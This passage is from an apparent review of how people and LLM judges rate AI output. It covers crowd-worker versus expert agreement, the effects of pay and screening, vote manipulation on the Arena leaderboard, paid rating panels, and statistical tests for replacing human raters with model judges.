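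Crowd workers can still recognise a large improvement. Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) found in *The Next Chapter* that Mechanical Turk workers and in-house judges gave consistent results when they rated stories by GPT-3 and older systems. On short stories, workers gave GPT-3 an average of 4.43 out of 5 for coherence and the older systems between 3.12 and 3.48. A gap that size is much easier to see than the difference between two leading models.

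Crowd workers again disagreed with experts in recent comparisons, though these are less direct tests of how people rate AI systems. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) measured agreement between the two groups with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 across aspects of empathy, with a median of 0.33. The crowd workers also gave higher scores than the experts. The researchers think the crowd workers responded to the writer's apparent good intentions instead of what the message expressed.

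*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, had 468 Prolific workers rate 900 assistant responses. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was low, with an alpha of 0.320. The researchers suspected that workers lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on the task. They had no expert panel to confirm this and relied on their own inspection of some of the responses.

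In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a text was singular or plural. The task was labelling text rather than rating AI output, but it shows how hard it can be to recruit experts. Local students with expertise in English got 80.8% right. Prolific workers who described themselves as experts in the English language got 68.5%, and those who did not got 69.0%. The students did better even though they were not native speakers and both groups of Prolific workers were. The researchers think the platform's description of "English language" expertise did not make clear that they wanted people who knew linguistics.

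### Why the gap is not an effect of pay

Experts differ from crowd workers in knowledge, practice and how they are selected, as well as in pay, and researchers tend to change several of these at once. After the story experiment, *RankGen* (2022), which describes a system for improving machine-written text, avoided Mechanical Turk workers because of poor quality and instead recruited people on Upwork with experience in writing, teaching or editing, at $25 an hour. If those people rated better, nobody could tell whether the pay, the platform or their experience was responsible.

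The story experiment is weak evidence that pay matters. Karpinska and colleagues say the teachers earned around $20 an hour, but the average rating times in their paper imply about $14, the minimum the researchers intended to pay the crowd workers. The teachers also received a fixed fee for the whole job, so they too could have earned more per hour by rushing. They may have taken more care because they knew the researchers, or because they were used to reading closely when marking students' writing.

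To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would have to recruit both crowd workers and experts and randomly assign people within each group to a low or a high rate. Everyone would need the same instructions, practice and number of items. Participants would also have to sign up before learning their rate, as in the experiments by Ho and colleagues. Researchers could also train a random half of the crowd workers to see how much training narrows the gap between the groups.

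An experiment that compares crowd workers with experts at different pay rates needs an answer key that does not come from the experts, who would otherwise be right by definition. Researchers could, for example, plant errors in some of the texts. Suppose crowd workers picked the better text 65% of the time at $10 an hour and 68% at $30, while experts picked it 80% of the time at $10. Tripling the crowd workers' pay would then close only 3 points of the 15-point gap.

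The experiment would also need about 3,900 independent judgements at each pay rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 68%. It would need more if each person made many judgements.

### Screening for workers who agree

A requester who cannot afford experts can look for the best crowd workers instead. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers who each had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. In the first test, workers learned the meaning of six qualities of a summary, such as coherence and faithfulness to the article, then judged whether each of three summaries had them. One item told them to ignore the question and pick particular answers. Sixty-two workers missed that instruction, and only 26 passed the test, which allowed one mistake.

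The second test had ten longer tasks that took about an hour in total, and 12 workers completed it. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found. Workers who failed bore some of the cost, since the first test paid $1, which Zhang and colleagues list as $2 an hour.

Screening greatly increased agreement when workers then scored how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight of the 12 selected workers finished the task, with an alpha of 0.534. Among 276 other workers who met the same basic requirements but had not taken the tests, alpha was only 0.080. A good approval record alone did little to identify workers who would agree with one another.

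The accuracy of the chosen workers is much less clear. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is wide enough to include both strong disagreement and strong agreement. Scores from workers at CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers find reliable participants, had a correlation of 0.08 with the experts' scores, with a similarly wide interval. Yet the two groups of workers' scores were significantly correlated with each other, so the workers may have shared a standard that the experts did not.

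The experts' alpha of 0.52 was no higher than that of the chosen workers, so the experts were not a reliable standard either. The screening also let through at least one careless worker, who submitted most of the tasks in the second test in less time than people usually need to read the article.

### Fluent but false answers

Some errors may persist even when raters pay attention. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, while others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji then collected pairwise comparisons from 377 Mechanical Turk workers with strong records and from 20 experts who each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

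They converted the choices into ratings using Elo, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Answer | Length | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | About 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct | About 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors | About 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar | About 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

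These ratings imply that a long correct answer has an expected score of 83% against a long answer with major errors when experts judge, but only 59% when crowd workers do. Crowd workers also favoured the long answer with major errors over the short correct one, with an expected score of 58%, while experts favoured the short correct answer, with 69%. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less precise, but the difference between the groups is large.

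Many of the major errors could be spotted without special knowledge. One answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. A rater who accepts that has probably not read it closely, so rewarding careful reading might help. Wu and Aji made workers wait 20 seconds before answering, but other workers have told researchers that people can do something else during a forced wait.

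Higher pay does less to help raters catch smaller errors, such as an invented name. Raters have to suspect that something is wrong before they look it up, and fluent writing gives them no reason to. Asking crowd workers to rate accuracy separately didn't help much either. They rated short correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955. The experts did better but were also swayed by length, and rated a long answer with one minor error above a short correct one.

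### What people expect of a model

A rater's opinion can also depend on what they have heard about a model. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this with 162 Prolific workers paid $12.50 an hour. Each worker read an introductory page and then used one of six GPT or Claude models. The page described the true model for a third of the workers, a more capable model from the same family for another third, and a less capable one for the rest.

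The participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Before and after the session, they rated how useful, easy to use and intelligent the model seemed.

Before typing anything, people who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, even though most people with a flattering description were using the weakest models and most of those with an unflattering one were using the strongest.

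The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which improved with the real model's capability. But the quality of a person's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. The standardised coefficients (how many standard deviations the opinion moves for each standard deviation of the predictor) were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, neither statistically significant. The coefficients for whether the model had met the person's expectations were 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence.

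Those last figures probably overstate the contrast. People who say a model exceeded their expectations are already close to saying they think better of it. The measure of quality was also noisy, which can hide a real relationship. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. The effect of the randomly assigned description is stronger evidence.

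Morabito and colleagues paid everyone the same hourly rate, so their study can't show whether better pay would reduce the effect. They offered a $10 prize for the best submission on each task, but the prize rewarded good work with the model, not a fair opinion of it. More money seems unlikely to correct an opinion that the rater sincerely holds. Hiding the model's name costs almost nothing and removes much of the problem, as long as raters can't recognise the model from its style.

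### When ordinary users are the right judges

Most of these studies measure crowd workers against experts or an answer key, which is the wrong standard for finding out what ordinary users prefer. English teachers have no special authority on which stories the public will enjoy, and in the story experiment their agreement with each other on likability was no better than chance, with an alpha of −0.01 for the human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2's. Specialists could also agree consistently and still be wrong about which of two chatbot answers a company's customers would rather receive.

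Crowd ratings show what users prefer only if the raters resemble the users and read the answers instead of clicking at random. Even an attentive crowd worker reads an answer about stress because they are paid to, while a user may have a real problem and so more reason to notice bad advice. Different groups of users can also prefer different systems, so an average rating may describe none of them well.

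Users may also prefer an answer only because they have not noticed that it is false. Wu and Aji expect the general public to behave more like the crowd workers than like the experts. If so, crowd ratings may predict well which answers people will accept, including the wrong ones. A developer could use the ratings to measure how appealing a model's answers are and, if the facts are checked separately, how easily its false answers mislead people.

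Gehrmann and colleagues describe research which found that crowd workers could rate several qualities of a summary but had great difficulty rating its usefulness. The researchers recommended using experts for that. Someone who hasn't read the original can't tell what the summary has left out, so users aren't always the right people to judge whether it is useful.

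## Leaderboards built on unpaid public votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, gets its ratings from people who are using chatbots for their own purposes. A visitor types any prompt and reads answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one, calling a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a visitor can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Visitors can also choose models by name to compare, but those votes do not affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

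Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes account of how strong each model's opponents were. On a chess-style scale, the probability that a visitor prefers model A to model B is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. A model with a score of 1500 should therefore beat one with 1460 in 55.7% of votes. Because a lead that small could be luck, Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold given the margins of error.

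The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in June 2026 that it had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had over 10 million visitors a month. The company makes money by selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis based on its users' feedback, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October 2026, investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures valued it at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

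AI companies cite their Arena scores when they release models. Researchers also use the rankings to check automated raters, so errors in the votes can spread to other evaluations.

### How careful the voters are

Voters get free use of the AI models but no money, and what they get doesn't depend on whether their votes are accurate. In terms of Ho and colleagues' model, the base payment and the bonus are both zero, so people vote carefully only if they enjoy it or find it useful.

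Some unpaid voters probably judge the answers carefully, since they chose the question and may need the answer. They also have less reason to rush than a crowd worker on flat pay, and a visitor who doesn't care can leave without voting. But checking whether an answer is true takes time, and a curious visitor might click any button just to see the models' names.

In *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founders (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the quality of its early votes. They took 160 votes from each of two match-ups and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the same answers. These experts did not know which model had written which answer, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine.

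Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81% of cases, while the two experts preferred it in 88% on average. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 76% of cases and the experts in 86% on average. Voters agreed with an individual expert 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 90% of the time in one match-up and 79% in the other.

If the experts were always right and voters erred only by clicking at random, about 18% of votes in the first match-up and 27% in the second would have to be random to produce these gaps. These figures probably overestimate carelessness, because Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall in agreement to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, which attentive people also do. With only 160 votes, each percentage could also be off by about six points through chance. Voters and experts still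 picked the same winner both times, but these were easy match-ups.

The founders also built a check that compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 normal users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" typed a hundred times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the 25 users with such prompts and one normal user.

### Apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary votes

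Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, estimated how far bad votes could change the ranking. They ranked 64 models using 55,000 published Arena votes and treated that ranking as correct. They then corrupted some of the votes and tracked how the rankings of three models changed.

The researchers imitated apathetic voters, who don't care about the outcome, by replacing 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones. For adversarial voters, they supposed that a developer could cast a share of the votes on its own model, always in its favour.

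| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random | 10% from an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 29 |

The best-known result is that a model can move by up to five places when 10% of votes are poor. Careless voting alone can cause a shift that large, but it doesn't reliably help any particular model. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose five places, another model fell five and the third did not move. With 5% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat had dropped two places. Zhao and colleagues report one result for each percentage rather than a range over repeated random draws, so another run could easily have moved different models.

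Much of this movement is due to the small number of votes, which averaged about 1,700 per model in this dataset. Even if every voter had been careful, the margin of error would be roughly 16 points either way, and where models have similar scores, a few points can move a model several places. With enough votes, random voting would not change the order, because it shrinks a model's lead without reversing it.

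An attacker does more harm because the false votes all push a model's score in the same direction. All three models rose, by 4, 11 and 7 places. If honest voters prefer a model half the time and an attacker casts 10% of the votes on it, all in its favor, its win rate rises to 55% and its score rises by about 35 points. More honest votes help only because the attacker must then cast more false ones to keep a 10% share.

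New models are easier targets because they start with few votes. Arena used to announce a pre-release model's score once it had 2,000 votes, so an attacker would have needed only 200 votes to make up 10% of the total. Zhao and colleagues also showed in October 2024 that they could get automated votes past the site's checks. They voted only for ties, to avoid favouring any model.

They call the third kind of vote arbitrary, meaning the voter tries hard but neither answer is clearly better. To study it, they recruited four computer science undergraduates who were keen on the subject, and gave them unlimited time and the chance to ask for clarification. The students compared answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" on reasoning, organisation, writing style and other qualities. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more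 than two raters. Agreement did not exceed 0.20 even when they compared GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o.

Zhao and colleagues argue that such votes are useful because they show that the models answer those questions about equally well. But such votes also make careless voters hard to catch, since a site that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would remove honest people too. The researchers suggest comparing the overall rankings implied by each person's votes, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. They also suggest asking voters for written reasons, though this would add work for people who came to use a chatbot.

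Nobody knows what share of Arena's voters are apathetic, and Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate it. They assumed 10% to show what would happen if the share were that large.

### The call to pay evaluators

In TechCrunch's April 2025 article *Crowdsourced AI benchmarks have serious flaws, some experts say*, Asmelash Teka Hadgu, co-founder of the AI company Lesan, and Kristine Gloria, formerly of the Aspen Institute, called for people who evaluate AI models to be paid. Pay could be justified as fair to the voters or as a way to make their votes more accurate, and the fairness argument is much easier to defend.

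Arena's votes are worth money. The site's total rose from about 3 million votes in April 2025 to 82 million in June 2026, an increase of roughly 68 million a year. By then, its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, or about $1.50 per vote at that rate. Arena has to pay for staff and for running the models out of that revenue, but it pays no cash to the voters whose judgements it sells.

Angelopoulos defends voting as a way for people to guide AI towards their values, and compares it to democracy. The comparison is awkward because the company sells model developers analysis of the votes, and an election authority does not do that for candidates. A better defence is that visitors get free access to leading models and may use them without voting. Few visitors can depend on the site for a living, as some workers depended on Mechanical Turk. Whether free access is a fair exchange depends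 on what it is worth to visitors and whether they understand how the company uses their votes. Someone could reasonably think voters deserve a share of the revenue even if paying them did not improve the ranking.

Paying for votes could easily make them less accurate. If Arena paid 25 cents a vote, it would spend about $17 million a year at the recent pace, and a person who clicked at random every ten seconds would earn $90 an hour. The money would attract people who had no question to ask. To keep them honest, Arena would need golden questions or repeated items, which are hard to use on a site where visitors write their own prompts. A much smaller payment would reduce the temptation, but might also put off people who now vote out of interest, as the experiments on token payments suggest.

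Paid workers are not reliably more careful either, as their hasty ratings in the story experiment by Karpinska and colleagues showed. Volunteers may bring an interest in the subject that pay does not create, as the planet-hunting project suggested.

Paying voters might help more against attackers. A company that pays people usually has to find out who they are, which makes it harder for one person to vote under many names. Arena could get the same benefit by verifying voters' identities without paying them, but it would lose some who prefer to stay anonymous.

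Pay would not change what voters sincerely like, either. Arena can adjust its scores for the length and formatting of answers, but *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a similar French site, reports that the researchers behind that adjustment could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

### Testing many versions in private

Paying voters better would also not change how AI companies choose which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and could then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The highest of many scores is partly luck, so it tends to overstate the model's quality even if every voter was careful. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

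LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated that picking the best score would gain a developer about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to turn an even match into a 51.6% win rate. It said this gain disappears as new votes come in, and promised to mark some heavily tested models' scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes.

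Fresh votes remove the luck, but not the advantage of having tried many versions to find the one that best suits Arena's voters. LMArena sees this as the benchmark helping developers find their best model, which is true if its voters like what other users need.

### A paid panel

The recruitment platform Prolific pays and selects the raters for its HUMAINE leaderboard. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain at £9 an hour. They sampled 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match the census. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models and compared the models on overall quality and four narrower criteria.

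Participants had to send at least three messages before voting. The median conversation had six turns, compared with an average of 1.3 in Arena's early data. The researchers used an AI system to detect signs of low effort, such as one-word messages, and removed anyone who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the sample. The low removal rate is encouraging, but a person can write sensible messages and still vote carelessly.

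Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among 28 models, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best. Petrova and colleagues contrast this with its 13th place on HELM, a set of automated tests. They do not compare their ranking with Arena's, so it is still unknown whether a paid panel would reorder Arena's leaderboard. If it did, pay would be only one possible reason, since the raters, conversations and checks also differ.

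The ranking depended on who was rating. A model's place in an age group differed from its overall place by 2.8 positions on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over; among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth.

Some of this is chance, because each group made only about 1,850 to 2,640 comparisons, or between 130 and 190 per model. But chance should have affected the ethnic and political groups about as much, so the larger shift with age is probably real. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mostly AI hobbyists and researchers. If they are also younger than the public, Arena's rankings may be accurate for its own visitors but less so for everyone else.

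A paid panel can correct for this by recruiting people who would never visit a voting site, but it costs far more per judgement. A session took about 15 minutes, or £2.25 in pay, so one session with every participant would cost about £53,000 before fees. Prolific sells access to paid participants, so it has an interest in showing that unpaid voters are not representative.

Even with pay and longer conversations, participants did not find every quality easy to judge. They called a tie in only 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or ordinary conversations, mostly requests for information, may have given people little basis for a judgment.

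## The case for automated raters and the tests of their agreement with people

A paid panel like Prolific's costs tens of thousands of pounds, and the requester has to pay again when new models come out. An LLM judge, a large language model that rates the output of AI systems in place of a person, costs far less and doesn't get tired. Researchers usually test whether it can replace people by comparing its judgements with human ratings, so the test is only as reliable as those ratings.

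### How an LLM judge works

A requester gives an automated rater instructions, the text to rate and a question, much as they would a human rater. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave several models the same instructions they gave a group of English teachers. For instance, they asked how enjoyable a story was on a scale from 1 to 5. The models answered in ordinary sentences, and a simple program extracted the score. ChatGPT sometimes replied that an AI could not experience enjoyment, so the researchers asked again until it gave a number.

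Many prompts include a rubric that explains what each score means. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) tests systems that revise the rules on who may join a clinical trial. Its judge, GPT-4o, compares each revision with the one the trial adopted. A score of 0 means the two have nothing in common, 2 means they partly overlap but with notable gaps, and 4 means they are fully equivalent.

The criteria can also differ from item to item. *AVENUE* (Kim, Jang and Yoo, 2026), a benchmark for systems that edit video and sound, gave the judge human-checked notes on what each edit should change and what it should leave alone. The judge gave some scores from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether the rest of the clip was unchanged.

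A judge can also choose the better of two answers. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which models came closer to human judgement when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes one prompt in which the model only states a preference, and another in which it first writes its own answer, then analyses both candidates and gives a verdict. The second approach depends on the model's ability to answer the question, and a GPT-4o judge that used it scored only 56.6% overall on the benchmark.

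The order of the answers can affect the judge's verdict. Suppose two systems are equally good, but on 30% of comparisons the judge picks whichever answer comes first. System A then wins 30% + 0.7 × 50% = 65% of the time if it always comes first, and 35% if it always comes second. Requesters therefore run each comparison in both orders and average the results, or count a win only when the judge picks the same answer twice. This doubles the cost, and it doesn't remove a preference for long answers, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

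### The founding results

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made the best-known early comparison with crowd workers in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers label tweets and news articles from a collection of 6,183, for example by topic or by stance on an American internet law. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

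Accuracy here meant agreement with political science students the researchers had trained, and only on texts where two students had given the same label. ChatGPT still made many mistakes. In deciding whether a text was relevant to a subject, a choice between two options, it was right 59% to 83% of the time, depending on the dataset. The researchers didn't vary the workers' pay, so the study can't show whether spending more than about 9 cents a label would have narrowed the gap. None of the tasks involved judging the output of an AI system.

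Chiang and Lee repeated an experiment in which Karpinska and colleagues had crowd workers rate stories written by people and by GPT-2, but used language models as the raters. They also hired three English teachers through Upwork for comparison.

| Rater | Coherence, human / GPT-2 | Likability, human / GPT-2 | Relevance, human / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 4.29 / 3.19 | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.35 / 2.38 |
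| text-davinci-003 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
| ChatGPT | 3.55 / 2.48 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 3.29 / 2.02 |

ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, rated the human stories higher, as the teachers did. But text-davinci-003's gap was much smaller than the teachers', at 0.28 points for coherence compared with 1.10. Two weaker models showed no clear preference.

The model's ratings of individual stories matched the teachers' only loosely. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, the model and the teachers put 56% to 72% of pairs of stories in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The teachers themselves hardly agreed about some qualities, with an alpha of 0.08 for the likability of the human-written stories.

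Chiang and Lee considered earlier results from Mechanical Turk "highly questionable", so they did not hire crowd workers. Their evidence that a model can rate stories better than crowd workers therefore comes from comparing their own results with another team's.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' judgments of chatbot answers with the choices of 58 experts on a set of test questions called MT-Bench and with votes from thousands of Chatbot Arena visitors. Strong models such as GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

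### The argument for replacement

These results support the argument that LLM judges should replace crowd workers, because the judges are cheaper, faster, more repeatable and at least as accurate.

Using an automated judge can save a lot of money on each judgement. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts in GDPval took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, which would cost $86 at median wages. But before trusting a judge with a new kind of task, a requester has to pay people to rate some of the items. Having three experts assess each of 100 such pieces would cost about $25,800. Systematic errors by the judge also reduce the value of collecting many cheap judgements.

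The speed of automated raters helps most while developers are still building a system and can't wait a week for human ratings. It also lets them try thousands of versions and keep the one the automated judge scores highest. As with private testing on Arena, that version may have scored well partly by luck and partly because it fits what that particular judge tends to rate highly.

The evidence on repeatability looks impressive. Gilardi and colleagues found that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time, and 97% of the time at a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Two trained students agreed 79% of the time, and two crowd workers agreed 56% of the time.

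However, this compares one model with itself and one person with another. A fairer test would have the same person rate the same items twice. Consistent ratings can also be inaccurate, and they can be reproduced only while the model is available. OpenAI has since withdrawn text-davinci-003, so nobody can rerun that part of Chiang and Lee's experiment.

The case for automated raters depends most on their accuracy, since a fast and consistent rater does harm if it gives high scores to the wrong responses. Where no answer key exists, researchers usually measure accuracy by agreement with people, which depends partly on who those people are and what question they answer.

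### Agreement on professional tasks

GDPval provides a demanding test, because its raters are experienced professionals and the work includes spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 and had it compare models' work with a human professional's. They gave each verdict a score of 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. If the expert's score is H and the grader's is A, their agreement on that comparison is

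1 − |H − A|

On average, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The five-point gap understates the difference, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would have scored at least 50%. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above 50%, about three-quarters of the experts' 20.8-point margin.

Agreement also depends on how easy the comparisons are. Experts judged GPT-4o's work better than the human's in only 12.5% of cases, so if there were no ties, a grader that always chose the human would have agreed with them 87.5% of the time on that model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for less capable models. The grader agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models, which the researchers link to evidence that models often favour their own responses.

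The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access and could run code in only one programming language, among other limits. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for expert comparison, which they still recommend.

In the clinical-trial study, agreement depended heavily on the form of the question. Ro and Abbasi-Asl checked their judge against ten experts. On the scale from 0 to 4, the weighted kappa between judge and experts was 0.694, within the range of 0.531 to 0.823 between experts. When the question was whether a revision was acceptable, kappa fell to 0.292, with a standard deviation almost as large. Part of the drop may be because the best systems averaged about 3, the lowest acceptable score. A disagreement between 2 and 3 lowers weighted kappa only slightly, but it counts as full disagreement on a yes-or-no question.

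Automated judges can do very well when the question is narrow. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, used GPT-4o to rate summaries of novels. The judge received a short passage and a list of its key facts rather than the whole book, then checked which facts the summary contained and whether it stated them correctly. The system agreed with three graduate students more than 90% of the time and did better than crowd workers.

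In one part of that study, the students judged whether the model's verdicts were correct, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had given their own verdicts first. The paper also reports costs up to 25 times lower, but compared with another automated evaluator, not with people.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to replace people, which an agreement rate alone doesn't show. At least three people and the judge rate the same items, usually between 50 and 100. The judge passes if it represents the group of people about as well as one of its members does.

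Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each compare the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, the researchers check whether Ann's choice or the judge's better matches Ben's and Carla's. Say Ann does better on 22 pairs, the judge does better on 18, and they tie on 60. A tie counts for both, so Ann does at least as well as the judge on 82% of pairs, and the judge does at least as well as Ann on 78%.

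The judge is 4 percentage points behind Ann, but the test only requires clear evidence that its true shortfall is smaller than a tolerance, ε (epsilon). The test statistic is the observed shortfall minus ε, divided by the standard error (about 0.063 here). With ε at 0.2, the statistic is (0.04 − 0.2)/0.063, or about −2.5, and the p-value is about 0.007, so the judge counts as beating Ann under this test.

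The researchers repeat the comparison, leaving out only Ben, then only Carla. Running several tests raises the chance of a false win, so they apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. With three raters, a judge that beats only one needs a p-value below about 0.009 for that win, and a judge that beats all three needs each p-value to be below about 0.027. The judge passes if its winning rate, the share of raters it beats, is at least half.

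Calderon and colleagues compare judges by their average advantage probability, which estimates how often a judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater. This measure doesn't depend on ε. In the example, it is the average of the 78% for Ann and the equivalent figures for Ben and Carla.

### The price of raters in the verdict

The tolerance, ε, accounts for the extra time and money that human raters require. Calderon and colleagues argue that, given this difference, a requester can reasonably accept a model judge that is slightly worse than people. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They also recommend a stricter value when raters are unreliable.

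With ε at 0.1, the p-value in the example rises to about 0.17 and the judge no longer beats Ann. The same 100 ratings would therefore count towards replacing Ann if she were an expert but not if she were a crowd worker.

If a platform raised its pay tenfold, a requester could justify a larger tolerance, and a judge that had failed might pass without having improved. Under this test, low pay therefore gives crowd workers some protection from being replaced. The choice of tolerance, ε, can decide the outcome. In the researchers' experiments, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3.

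Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with the right prompting technique. But on expert comparisons from MT-Bench, the questions that Zheng and colleagues had used, no model given only instructions beat any of the experts, even with ε at 0.2.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that models agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another on 66% of comparisons. But each expert had rated only about 82 items, and a judge passes the test only if the ratings show that it is no worse than people. A judge can therefore fail either because it is worse or because there are too few ratings to show that it isn't.

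That makes the test hard to use with a crowd. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only 10 pairs, too few to test the judge properly against any one person. The researchers therefore ignored the winning rate and relied on the average advantage probability, which has no passing threshold.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) present a version of the original test for such data. Their team includes all three inventors of the original. They draw three human ratings for each item, replace one with the judge's, and calculate alpha for both sets. They repeat this many times on random samples of the items. The judge passes if the results clearly show that the replacement increases disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by less than 10%. For example, if the human ratings have an alpha of 0.6, the mixed set's alpha must stay above 0.56.

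The tests covered 18 models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on up to 20 datasets each. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each judge used the prompting technique that suited it best. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one technique. The task mattered more than the choice of judge. With the standard prompt, every judge passed the test on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed it on the datasets about persuasion, loneliness or hate speech.

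One dataset consisted of small photographs with known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the right judges passed the test. People labelled these images correctly 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right.

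A judge that rates at random can pass the test when people barely agree. Suppose three raters have an alpha of 0.05 and a random judge replaces one of them. Two of the three pairs of raters now include the random judge, so alpha falls to about a third of its value, or 0.017. The loss of 0.033 is within the permitted loss of 0.095, so the random judge passes. If people's alpha is 0.3, the loss is 0.2 and the permitted loss is only 0.07, so the random judge fails.

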